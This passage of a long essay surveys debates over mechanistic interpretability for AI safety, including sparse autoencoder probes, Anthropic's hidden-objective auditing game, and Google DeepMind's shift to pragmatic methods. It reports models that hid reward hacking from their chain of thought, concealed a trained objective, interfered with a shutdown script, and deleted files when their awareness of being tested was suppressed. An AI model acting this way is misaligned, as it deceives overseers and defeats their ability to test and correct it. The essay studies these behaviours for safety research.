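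Casper had complained that researchers picked convenient examples, studied toy models, relied too much on human labour and seldom combined their methods. Nobody had publicly reported using an interpretability technique in a leading product such as ChatGPT. The developers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, filtered its output by measuring how closely each picture's embedding matched a list of forbidden concepts. Segerie admitted that the method was crude, but interpretability research had produced nothing more convenient.

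Segerie thought that almost anything one might do with interpretability was probably easier without it. He expected that if DeepMind announced it had caught a language model deceiving people, its researchers would have found the deception mainly by prompting the model. He also disputed Nanda's use of induction heads as an example of how interpretability could help foresee sudden changes. Researchers had seen the change in the loss curve and in simple copying tests, and interpretability explained it afterwards, as it did with grokking.

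Richard Ngo, a researcher, commented on the post that this was the wrong type of reasoning about new science. He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before anyone understood it, and that Galileo could not have justified astronomy by its practical benefits. Ngo thought that a promising field needed deep problems, striking phenomena and quick feedback from experiments, and that interpretability had all three. Segerie answered that this would justify almost any research. Another critic in the thread said people had been making similar promises for more than seven years.

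Shah gave a more practical reply, that interpretability could create new abilities for other safety methods to use. For example, two models debating before a human judge might criticise each other's internal reasoning as well as each other's stated arguments. After a worrying incident, developers might find out whether the model had schemed or had lacked some knowledge. Shah wanted more work applying interpretability to practical tasks, even where other methods were currently better, because someone who has misunderstood a model will usually fail at the task. He had become less keen on tracing more circuits by hand.

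Ngo's argument is a good reason to study neural networks without a finished plan, but it doesn't settle how many people should do so or for how long. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a dialogue with Nanda and others, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research called the field a reasonable bet for some resources. He was willing to support methods that could not yet compete with others, as a government might support a young industry, provided that researchers eventually compared them. Casper's criticisms were also compatible with working in the field, and he and Nanda both co-wrote the 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues.

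### How complete would an explanation have to be?

Greenblatt had written in his comment on Segerie's post that mechanistic interpretability, which builds up from small components, would probably have to succeed very ambitiously to be useful. Researchers would have to be able to explain 90% of what training had put into almost any randomly chosen part of a model. As a rough test, a model rebuilt from their explanation should perform as well as one trained with 90% of the original computing power. This probably means explaining well over 99% of the loss, because the last improvements in loss take the most computing power.

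Such an explanation would be very long. Greenblatt guessed that human concepts could make it at most 1,000 times shorter than the model. For a model with a trillion parameters, counted at one bit each, that would leave at least a billion bits. At 10 bits a word, this is 100 million words, or about 200,000 pages. He estimated that the account of curve detectors in InceptionV1, one of the field's best, explained about 50% of the loss and probably well under 10% of what training had contributed.

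Many interpretability researchers did not think their plans required anything so complete. Greenblatt himself thought that methods that start from a high-level question, such as whether a model is lying, had a clearer path to being useful. His standard therefore counts most against the theories in the first row of the table.

Segerie's objection to listing every feature of a model would apply even if the list were complete. A feature for guns may show only that a model can recognise them. The abilities that worry people, such as hacking or flattery, come from many features working together. A model's awareness of its own situation might consist of separate features for the date, its location and its users' needs, and removing them would make the model less useful.

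Segerie quoted Evan Hubinger's point that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception when someone inspects it. A factory-cleaning robot has no plan for what it would do in a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan to do so, and may behave well because that is a good strategy while people are watching. Hubinger had also described eight levels of transparency, of which only the top two offered some defence against deception. Segerie judged that the field had reached level two.

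Hubinger agreed that detecting deception was extremely difficult but replied that every other method was harder. Segerie had recommended monitoring the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Segerie put the chance that dangerous models would have to reason in readable text at about 60%, while the researcher who proposed the hypothesis put it at 20%. Hubinger doubted that a model would need to write out its deception in readable text. He added that if it did, and developers trained it to stop, it might only learn to leave the deception out of the text.

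Later evidence supported this last concern. In an interview with Rob Wiblin (2025), Nanda described an OpenAI experiment in which models that cheated on programming tests often mentioned the cheating in their chain of thought. After OpenAI trained the chain of thought to look better, the models still cheated a good deal but no longer mentioned it. Readable reasoning was therefore useful only as long as developers did not train against it. Nanda had said the same about tools for reading activations.

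### Did interpretability take people from better work?

Segerie also thought too many newcomers chose interpretability. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, the London training programme, were on the subject. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons attracted 3.12 times as many participants as its other hackathons, and the interpretability places at MATS were among the hardest to get. He believed many of these newcomers would reduce AI risks more by creating tests for dangerous abilities, working on regulation or explaining the problem to the public. He was less sure that the imbalance existed among senior researchers.

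The organiser of the latest ARENA course objected that its final projects were meant to teach engineering and teamwork, and did not show what participants would do next. Participants had left the course with a better opinion of technical safety research in general. The organiser had chosen interpretability over a career in finance, not over another branch of AI safety. Other commenters said that people work better on problems that excite them and give quick results, so a funder cannot simply move a good interpretability researcher to policy. Ngo rejected most of Segerie's argument but accepted, based on these figures, that newcomers were probably giving interpretability too much weight.

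By 2025 Nanda largely agreed. He told Wiblin that the field probably attracted too many people compared with other alignment research, because its puzzles were appealing and its teaching materials, many of which he had produced, were better. He advised people with no strong preference to choose a more neglected subject, but thought he would be much less effective in one himself.

The ARENA and hackathon figures show that interpretability was popular, and Nanda's explanation for this is convincing. But they don't measure how much other research it displaced, because nobody followed similar people who had no chance to study it. Segerie had also objected that interpretability could help developers build stronger AI, and that training against it would teach models to evade it. Shah pointed out that both objections apply to almost any technique for making models safe. Segerie replied that he thought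 governance deserved priority over most alignment work, and that he had chosen interpretability as a narrower target for criticism. The dispute over talent is therefore partly about whether to make powerful AI safe or to delay building it.

### False reassurance and the claim to the House of Lords

Segerie worried that interpretability would make people feel more in control of AI than they were. Connor Leahy, head of the AI safety company Conjecture, went further in *Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety* (2023). He called the work of Olah's team brilliant but at a very early stage, and thought that for the moment it did more to make companies such as Anthropic look safe than to reduce the danger.

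The best-known misuse of interpretability's promise was in evidence that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz submitted in 2023 to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models. The firm noted that supporters of AI safety guidelines often described models as black boxes, whose reasoning nobody can see, and asserted that recent advances had "resolved" this problem. It gave this as a reason to trust open-source models.

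Interpretability researchers called the claim false, because no one could explain how a leading model produced its answers. The field's best-known results at the time concerned one narrow task in GPT-2 small and a transformer with a single layer. Publishing a model's weights lets anyone examine them but does not explain what the numbers mean. A lawmaker who believed the claim could have concluded that no rules were needed for models that nobody understood. Even Amodei, one of the field's most optimistic supporters, wrote in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work".

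### Amodei's case for urgency

Amodei described a race between interpretability and the growing abilities of AI. He thought systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as early as 2026 or 2027, and considered it basically unacceptable to deploy them without knowing how they worked. He wanted something like a brain scan for AI that would have a high chance of revealing a model's tendency to lie or seek power, and weaknesses that let users bypass its safeguards.

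Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems by 2027, but Amodei's strong bet was that a sophisticated and reliable scan, able to diagnose even very advanced AI, would take five to ten years, which means 2030 to 2035. On that forecast, the powerful systems would arrive years before the scan was ready. Amodei acknowledged that there might not be enough time, which was why he wanted the research to go faster.

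Amodei based his optimism on three recent advances. The first was the dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, which he said contained over 30 million features, although most of them were dead. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts. The second was circuit tracing. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model activated a feature for Texas, which together with "capital" led to "Austin". Researchers had also seen a model plan ahead for a rhyme. They had found only a small number of these circuits, largely by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

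The third was an exercise in which one group gave a model a flaw and several others tried to find it. More than one group succeeded, and some of them used interpretability productively. This was the most relevant evidence for safety, but researchers had planted the flaw. Amodei accepted that a gap remained between the scientific results and their practical use.

He thought interpretability should serve as a test set for alignment, like exam questions that a student has not seen. In his view, developers should be very hesitant to train a model to produce reassuring scans, because the scan would then stop being an independent check. They should also avoid scanning and adjusting the same model too often, since each adjustment passes a little information about the test into training. Nanda had taken a similar position in 2022.

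Amodei asked other companies, academics and neuroscientists to work on interpretability. He proposed that governments require developers to disclose how they use interpretability in testing. He did not propose making scans compulsory, because it was unclear what such a law should require. He also supported limits on chip exports to China, which he hoped would give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could use to work on interpretability. His company, Anthropic, also had a commercial interest in the subject, since Amodei expected that it could sell explainable AI to industries such as mortgage lending, where the law requires reasons for a decision.

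### Can anyone explain a complex system from its parts?

Within weeks, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott published *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argued that a neural network is a complex system, with huge numbers of parts joined by many weak connections, and that scientists rarely understand such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists, for example, do not track every molecule in the atmosphere. Models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that the organisation of the parts matters more than any single part.

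Their second argument was that any description short enough for a person to keep in mind must leave out unusual cases, which are often where a system becomes dangerous. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and a person can keep about a paragraph in mind, or less than a kilobyte, so the description would have to be more than a billion times smaller than the weights. If so short a description captured what the model does, developers could presumably have built something much simpler.

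Hendrycks and Hiscott also argued that the returns from a decade of interpretability research were "roughly nonexistent". In 2021 researchers showed that a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning on one set of sentences and a different one on another. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months tracing one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and the parts they identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott's history is too harsh in places. They write that saliency maps barely changed when researchers randomised a network, but Adebayo and colleagues had found this only for some kinds of map.

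In the interview with Wiblin, Nanda answered the argument about levels by pointing out that chemotherapy works because doctors know something about how cells divide, even though cells are tiny compared with bodies. Nanda also argued that neural networks differ usefully from the weather, because a model sometimes has a single direction for an idea as abstract as the economy of wartime Britain, and no atom corresponds to anything like that. Nanda agreed that the field had focused too narrowly on one level, that of neurons and dictionary entries, and could not say in advance which level would work best.

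The argument about length is sound against attempts to summarise a whole model in a paragraph. It is weaker against narrow questions, such as whether a model believes it is being tested, which may have short answers even if the model is large. Hendrycks and Hiscott still supported research on models' internals. They objected to building explanations from small parts, and to the share of money and attention that this approach received. They recommended representation engineering, which Hendrycks had helped to develop and which works with patterns across many neurons.

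### One layer among several

Two weeks later Nanda, by then the leader of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, published *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He had once believed that interpretability offered a realistic path, and perhaps the only one, to highly reliable safeguards. He reasoned that a deceptive model could output whatever people wanted to hear, but that faking its internal reasoning should be much harder. He now thought this argument was unfair to other methods, because people rejected behavioural tests for being imperfect while overlooking equally serious flaws in interpretability.

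Sparse autoencoders leave part of a model's activity unexplained, and researchers have no correct answers to check their findings against. Besides its clearer mechanisms, a model seems to contain a long tail of special rules and partly learned patterns. A very capable model might also learn to structure its reasoning so that the tools miss it. Above all, researchers can find evidence of deception but can hardly prove its absence. Nanda asked whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model.

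One reader suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could get around this by running only the part they understood, which would leave out anything hidden in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations covered perhaps 20% to 50% of the tiny pieces of a model they addressed. Nanda thought such a reconstruction could also include things nobody had really understood, but he mainly doubted that anyone could reach 99.9%.

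Nanda recommended using several imperfect safeguards together. A probe that takes little compute might check everything a model does and trigger a slower, more compute-intensive test when it finds something suspicious. How much this helps depends on whether the safeguards fail in the same cases. Suppose a probe misses 20% of deceptive actions, and so does a second model that reads the chain of thought. Together they miss only 4% if their failures are independent, but still miss 20% if they fail on exactly the same actions. Nanda valued interpretability largely because its errors were likely to differ from those of behavioural tests.

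Interpretability could also improve those tests, for example by changing a model's activations so that it no longer represents its situation as a test. It could help to explain strange behaviour too, although simpler methods sometimes do this well enough. Nanda's team investigated a model that, while solving maths problems, interfered with a script meant to shut it down. The researchers read the model's chain of thought rather than its activations, and found signs of confusion about whether to finish the problems first. When they told it that allowing the shutdown was more important, the interference stopped completely.

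### Where Amodei and Nanda disagree

Nanda later added a note to his post admitting that Amodei had not called interpretability the only reliable path. Amodei wrote in his essay that other techniques are needed, and one reader pointed out that Anthropic had recommended a mix of methods since 2023. Both men wanted more research and warned against training models to satisfy interpretability tools.

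Nanda and Amodei also used different standards. Nanda suggested that a highly reliable safeguard against AI far more intelligent than people might mean one with a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Amodei's target for 2027 was to detect most problems. A tool could meet that target and still be much too weak for Nanda's purpose.

But Amodei and Nanda disagreed about what the research was likely to achieve. Amodei thought Anthropic was close to "cracking interpretability in a big way". Nanda did not expect any method to become highly reliable against superintelligence without a major breakthrough, though he would not predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover. He also thought reading the chain of thought was probably a better place to start for the first very powerful systems. Amodei put less trust in what a model says or does when investigators are looking for deceit.

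Amodei and Nanda differed most on what a developer may conclude from a scan that finds nothing. Amodei expected scans to become a key part of deciding whether to release the most capable models. Nanda thought failing to find deception "tells us little". They were closer on catching a model that did have bad aims. Nanda was more hopeful about this, and Amodei thought interpretability was the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence that AI is dangerous. An AI control researcher, commenting on Nanda's post, doubted that evidence from inside a model would persuade anyone who had not seen the model misbehave.

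Nanda told Wiblin he had gone from seeing a low chance of an incredibly big success to seeing a high chance of a medium one. In December 2025 he announced that his team had reorganised its work around that view.

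## 2025: tests on safety tasks and Google DeepMind's change of strategy

Nanda's team had started to change direction well before December. In March 2025, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published a study of how SAEs performed on a safety task, rather than how well they reconstructed a model's activations.

### Four teams search for a hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a language-model version of the auditing game that Olah's Clarity team had played with image classifiers. One team trained a hidden objective into Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective.

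The objective was to get high scores from reward models. Anthropic trains its chatbots partly with a reward model, a second model that scores their answers in imitation of human judges. A chatbot can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The researchers invented 52 such mistakes, such as giving high scores to any recipe containing chocolate, even one for an omelette. They trained Haiku on documents that presented all 52 as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also began to exploit mistakes they had left out of this second stage. The behaviours had nothing in common except that, according to the documents, reward models scored them highly, so the researchers could be confident that Haiku was pursuing high scores. At first it freely admitted this, so they trained it not to.

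Only three of the four investigating teams could search a representative sample of the model's training data. After a period of open investigation, every team received one of the 52 behaviours. They had to explain what caused it and list the model's other bad behaviours with the same cause.

The three teams with the training data succeeded and the fourth failed. The successful teams all found the few training documents about reward models, and could then read the list of mistakes or ask the model for it. Some clues came from conversation. The model gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy when asked to rate its own personality. When investigators started its answer for it, as if in a private notepad, it sometimes continued with a reminder not to mention reward models.

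The best-performing team used an SAE and found the documents after 90 minutes of work by one researcher. The team gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the entries that became active. One entry responded most strongly to training documents about the mistakes of reward models. The SAE seemed to have revealed information that the model had learned but would not output.

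Anthropic then tried an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query. With the same sentence as the query, it found the documents equally well. Both the sentence and the documents were about AI systems behaving in unintended ways, so finding them did not require looking inside the model.

The SAE did better when investigators started from a particular odd answer, such as an omelette recipe that included chocolate. Searching the training data for a chocolate omelette only turns up more recipes. But while the model was writing the recipe, the active SAE entries included some about reward-model mistakes as well as some about cooking. By switching the reward-model entries on and off, the researchers showed that these entries had caused the model to add the chocolate, which a search of the training data can't show.

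The game still leaves the value of SAEs unclear. The winning SAE method also relied on the training data, and only one team had to work without the data, so its failure could have had other causes. A real model's bad aims may not come from a small set of documents that state them explicitly. Anthropic concluded that the work did not yet show whether interpretability helps with audits in practice.

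### Detecting harmful requests

Google DeepMind chose a task that was easier to score. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, all from Nanda's team or its collaborators at the company, tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests to a chatbot. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to support ambitious safety work, they should already enable something that simpler methods did not.

They had reason to expect SAEs to do well. An ordinary linear probe uses every activation, so it can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe that uses only a few SAE entries, each standing for a recognisable concept, should be less prone to this, so it might do better on unfamiliar prompts.

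The team used activations from layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2. The training examples were harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, both public collections. To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks, texts meant to get round a model's refusals, to some of the harmful requests. They also included prompts that looked harmful but made a harmless request, such as asking only how many words the text contained.

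The unfamiliar prompts came from other collections, including one of innocent requests that models often refuse by mistake. They also contained different jailbreaks and innocent instructions, such as to repeat the text in capitals. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 for checking the probes on familiar kinds of prompt, and 3,850 unfamiliar ones.

The ordinary probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Probes that used a single SAE entry could not fit the training examples. With about 20 entries, an SAE probe did nearly as well as the ordinary one on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

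The SAEs also lost some of the relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary probe on an SAE's reconstruction of the activations, its score fell by about 0.002 on familiar test prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

The researchers could not say exactly why the SAE probes did worse. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, or the SAEs may not have learned those concepts cleanly. An SAE can also have entries for accidental differences between the two sets of examples, and a probe that uses fewer entries can still rely on them. The team was no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should have beaten the ordinary probe. The result is therefore better evidence about whether SAEs are useful for this task than about whether models have the kind of features SAEs are designed to find.

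The SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. One of the entries that best separated the two sets responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and other differences in format, which probably improved the ordinary probe's results on unfamiliar prompts and so makes the comparison a little unfair to SAEs. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could reveal such flaws too, for instance reading the texts that most strongly activate an ordinary probe.

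Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe on a much wider range of datasets. SAE probes rarely did better, and mainly when many labels were wrong. In a post about the project, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers recall that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong, simple method to compare them with. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both studies, so the two are not fully independent. In Anthropic's earlier comparison, which concerned biological misuse, SAE features did slightly better.

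Smith and colleagues decided to make fundamental SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in it. They did not think SAEs were useless, and they wrote that the probe results alone would not have changed their plans. Other groups had also gotten poor results using SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge from them.

A later experiment showed that an SAE can get a respectable reconstruction score while missing most of the features it is supposed to find, which may explain what had gone wrong with the usual scores. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although they explained about 71% of the variation in the data. Real activations may differ from the artificial ones.

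### Tracing a single answer

Anthropic's interpretability team was meanwhile trying to show how features combine to produce an answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs, diagrams of the steps from one prompt to one answer, to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Making a graph takes several stages:

1. The researchers train a replacement for the model's MLPs. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, calls it a cross-layer transcoder. It imitates what the MLPs calculate, but uses features that are mostly inactive and often have a recognisable meaning. The version for Haiku had 30 million.
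2. They run the prompt and copy the original model's attention patterns into the replacement model. They also add "error nodes", which supply whatever the features failed to reproduce.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. They discard the small contributions and draw the rest as a graph.
4. They label the remaining features and group related ones by hand.
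5. They return to the original model, suppress or activate a group of features, and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

The error nodes show how much of an answer remains unexplained. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 3 units of input from features for Texas, 2 from features for naming a capital, 1 directly from features for Dallas, and 2 from error nodes. A quarter of its input would then be unexplained.

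Amodei's example about the capital of the state containing Dallas came from this study. The graph showed that Haiku used two routes to reach the answer "Austin". In one, it first identified the state as Texas, a step it would not have needed if it had memorised the answer from a similar sentence. The other led more directly from Dallas to Austin.

The researchers then tested the graph on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave an answer that was not a capital. They also replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used the intermediate step, since a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not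 produce the capital of California.

The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and even those graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Because the replacement model reuses the original's attention patterns, the graphs also do not show why the model attended to one word and not another.

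Lindsey and colleagues compared their method to a microscope, whose value depends on the discoveries it makes possible. They did not test whether it beat a simpler method at a safety task, a test Smith and colleagues had run on SAEs. A few months later, Jack Lindsey's group took part in a study that affected safety testing more directly.

### A model that recognised its tests

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic tested it in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour. Its rate of misbehaviour had fallen to zero on some of these tests, but its responses often mentioned that it was being tested. The researchers wanted to know whether it would behave equally well if it didn't recognise the tests.

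The researchers obtained steering directions in two ways. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the model became more aware of evaluations during the later stages of training, and SAE features related to evaluations became more active. Some of the directions came from these features. The others came from pairs of contrasting prompts, where one prompt described the assistant as "an AI having a conversation with a user" and the other described an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation". The researchers used the difference between the two sets of activations to steer the model away from the idea of a test.

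Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the model's safety report, describes a scenario in which the model has been sharing a company's proprietary techniques with students. The model learns from company emails that a scan may soon expose this, and that maintenance work will let it delete the files without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete them. When Anthropic suppressed its awareness of being tested, it carried out its routine tasks and then deleted the files. Its normal answer had not mentioned a test, so it may have recognised one without saying so.

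The effect varied a good deal between tests:

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 normally | With awareness suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4, its predecessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios with a chance to misbehave unseen | 0% | Up to about 8% | About 11% |
| Sabotaging research | 0% | A few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 0% | 0% | Not given |

Sonnet 4.5 had remarked on being tested in all 50 trials of the research test, so "a few per cent" means one or a few trials. A version of the model from partway through training reacted more strongly to the steering and in some cases misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4. Anthropic took this as evidence that the later training had improved the model's behaviour as well as its ability to notice tests.

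Steering may also have directly caused some of the misbehaviour. The direction for "this is a test" could partly represent ethical behaviour, so suppressing it would make the model less ethical in any situation. Anthropic thought this unlikely, because the contrasting prompts did not mention good or bad behaviour, but could not rule it out. Steering might also have damaged the model's reasoning. The steered model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual when a model misbehaves on such tests. In a separate set of longer audits, the strongest directions produced much more concerning behaviour than randomly chosen SAE features did at the same strength, so general disruption from steering probably does not explain all of the misbehaviour.

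The study shows that Sonnet 4.5's original score of zero was not a reliable measure of how the model would behave if it failed to recognise a test. The 8% figure isn't its true rate of misbehaviour either, because it comes from one set of invented scenarios and a model in an artificial state. As the news site Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* pointed out, the study doesn't show that the model was secretly malicious. Even with its awareness of being tested suppressed, the final model behaved at least about as well as earlier Claude models.

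The result impressed researchers elsewhere because a safety test had stopped working on a leading model, and people who knew how to manipulate a model's internals had partly repaired it. Writing more realistic tests, the obvious alternative, was difficult because Sonnet 4.5 could often recognise text that another model had written, which ruled out most of the easy ways to produce them. In a talk in December 2025, Nanda also stressed how simple the method was. Researchers had hoped for years to reverse engineer models almost completely, but this result came from subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another.

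Nanda's account slightly understates the usefulness of SAEs. SAE features helped Anthropic's researchers notice that the model's awareness of being tested was growing. In the longer audits, an SAE feature for fake or suspicious content was one of the two directions that produced several kinds of concerning behaviour. But this feature did not clearly work better than the pairs of prompts, which take almost no effort to make.

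### Google DeepMind's new programme

On 1 December 2025, Nanda's team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which it gave up the goal of completely reverse engineering neural networks. The team had found progress towards that goal disappointing. SAEs still left large errors, and models often compensated when researchers removed a component, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small had done. Newer models also reasoned at length and used outside tools, which made their behaviour much harder to trace to a single calculation. But they showed behaviour that safety researchers had previously only predicted, so researchers had more to study directly.

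The new programme starts from a goal that would help to make AGI safe, which the team calls a North Star. One example is to stop future models from acting differently when people test them. Researchers cannot experiment on future models, so they choose a proxy task that they can measure on a current one. For example, they might try to suppress a behaviour that depends on the model recognising a test. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince the researchers that they had made progress towards the North Star.

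By this standard, the team had spent much of 2024 improving the wrong measure. It had designed SAEs that reconstructed activations more accurately, but nobody could say how accurate they needed to be or what a slightly smaller error would make possible. Tests on actual tasks were more informative. They showed that SAEs were good at suggesting explanations researchers had not thought of, but worse than simple probes and steering when researchers already knew which concept they were interested in.

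The team still lets curiosity guide a project, but only for a limited time, and it aims for two weeks. After that, the researchers should look for an objective test of what they think they have found, which can be as simple as predicting what a particular change to the model will do. If they can't find a test, they may set one more limited period or move on.

A project by Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, participants in the MATS training programme, shows how this can work. To find out what a language model learns when developers train it to reason, they compared a reasoning model with the model it came from. The two models' predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to check its work. If the researchers supplied the "Wait", the original model could continue quite well. This suggested that the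 training might have mostly taught the model *when* to go back. To test this, they let the original model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to decide when it should go back. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

The team also recommends that researchers start with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the chain of thought, or using a probe or a steering direction, and develop something more complicated only if these fail. When the team investigated the model that interfered with its own shutdown, it followed this rule, and reading the chain of thought was enough. The team now counts any attempt to explain a model's behaviour as part of its work, even without using the model's internals. Its work also includes any use of the internals, for explanation or for other purposes.

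Nanda and his colleagues called reverse engineering "one bet among several" and did not ask everyone to abandon it. They directed their advice at researchers who share their aim of making AGI safe and want results within about ten years. They especially valued work that could help within two to five years, because AGI might arrive that soon. But they wanted people who pursue complete understanding to show that their methods help with tasks, a standard many of those people do not accept.

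The team denied in advance that it was trying to prove its usefulness to Google, and said it had a lot of freedom to choose its research. There is no independent evidence either way, though Stephen Casper and Buck Shlegeris, who were outside the large AI companies, had argued for similar tests. Funders were also turning towards applications in 2025, but the team attributed its change of strategy to its own research results and the changes in AI models.

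*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field, soon listed pragmatic interpretability as a separate agenda. The category was already loosely defined, since the survey's list of people associated with the approach includes Dario Amodei, who had called in April 2025 for something like a complete brain scan of AI.

### When a proxy stops tracking the goal

A measure often becomes less useful once people try to improve their score on it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a lie detector that only notices when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It would score very well on a test made of such cases but miss more careful deception. The team advises researchers to keep asking how their proxy measure could differ from the real goal, to try it on other data, and to replace it if it stops being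 informative.

This is sensible, but it leaves open how anyone would notice a bad proxy. The real goal usually concerns models that do not exist yet, so researchers have nothing to compare the proxy with. Nanda's team, for example, praised the auditing game as a proxy for finding hidden aims, yet acknowledged that some successful investigations amounted to an elaborate search for suspicious documents. Anthropic discovered this weakness because it tried semantic search on the same problem. Comparing a method with a simple alternative can therefore expose a bad proxy as well as a bad method, but only if someone thinks of the right alternative.

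A commenter on the post raised a related problem with one of the team's favourite simple methods, which is to write the start of a model's answer for it. This can make today's models reveal secrets, but a cleverer model may recognise the trick. The commenter suggested testing methods on models that researchers had taught about such tricks, because these would resemble future systems more closely than ordinary models do.

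One of the post's authors agreed that such a model could help test a specific prediction. But he doubted that researchers would learn much by exploring it freely, since they might only discover quirks of its training. He preferred to study problems that arise in real models, such as Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests. Both positions involve a guess about which present-day model is most like a future one, and no one can check that guess yet.

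### Does scoring by tasks discard understanding?

Other critics thought the programme would cause researchers to stop trying to understand models. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), the blogger yogesh wrote that interpretability has two "scoreboards", one for understanding a model and one for improving a result, and that a method can do well on either without doing well on the other. Yogesh argued that if researchers must always beat simple methods that ignore a model's internals, they will keep the projects that improve a number, drop those that explain something, and be slower than people who never look inside the model.

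The team had already answered part of this in its 2025 post, which pointed out that a proxy task can test understanding itself. In the auditing game, for example, investigators had to explain why a model behaved as it did. Similarly, researchers who claim that a single direction controls whether a model refuses requests can predict that removing it will make the model answer harmful ones, then test that prediction. For projects meant to explain something, the team thought that making a prediction that could turn out wrong mattered more than beating other methods.

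That answer works for explanations that lead to a prediction within a few weeks, but it is less reassuring for research that takes longer. Lindsey told the team that he found objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not much help during the research. Even the Sonnet 4.5 study, one of the team's favourite examples, began when his group wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in ordinary use. In another project, researchers spent a month or two exploring what a model's "assistant" character consists of before they found a direction that might make it harder to jailbreak. The team accepted that the researchers might have found nothing if they had started with a proxy task. It replied that Lindsey's group had unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where interesting discoveries are easier to make, and that most researchers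 have neither.

Richard Ngo, who had defended interpretability as a new science against Segerie in 2023, objected to the team's whole way of choosing projects. He doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would change the world, especially if they had considered only plans that would work within ten years. Rohin Shah, whom the team credits with reaching many of its conclusions earlier, answered that the vast majority of progress comes from more modest steps. He thought such steps could greatly reduce the risk from AI even if none of them solved the problem. Much of their disagreement was about whether safety requires a deep theory of intelligence, which a better way of scoring interpretability projects would not settle.

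At a workshop that month, David Bau, whose group at Northeastern University had received several interpretability grants, made a case similar to Ngo's. The written version, *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), describes how Venetian glassmakers were already producing spectacles when Galileo used their glass to build telescopes. The city's senators valued the telescope for spotting distant ships. Galileo also pointed it at the sky, for no practical purpose, and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau wanted interpretability researchers to ask what thinking and belief are, even if the answers don't help to detect deception.

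A reader objected that Galileo had not been idly curious, since he hoped to learn whether the Earth moves round the Sun. Bau agreed and revised the text. The correction brings his position closer to that of Nanda's team, which also wants exploration to have a purpose, though a two-week limit would still rule out many questions as large as Galileo's. The team conceded that undirected research might produce the most important discoveries and that some people should do it, but thought the field already had plenty of it because researchers enjoy it.

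On 5 December, Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's work on SAEs for GPT-4, published the fullest defence of the old goal of full understanding. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, written in a personal capacity, he compares the simple methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the overall picture can be wrong. Full understanding would be more like using a proper debugger, which immediately shows which assumptions were mistaken. Gao also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail on a new kind of model.

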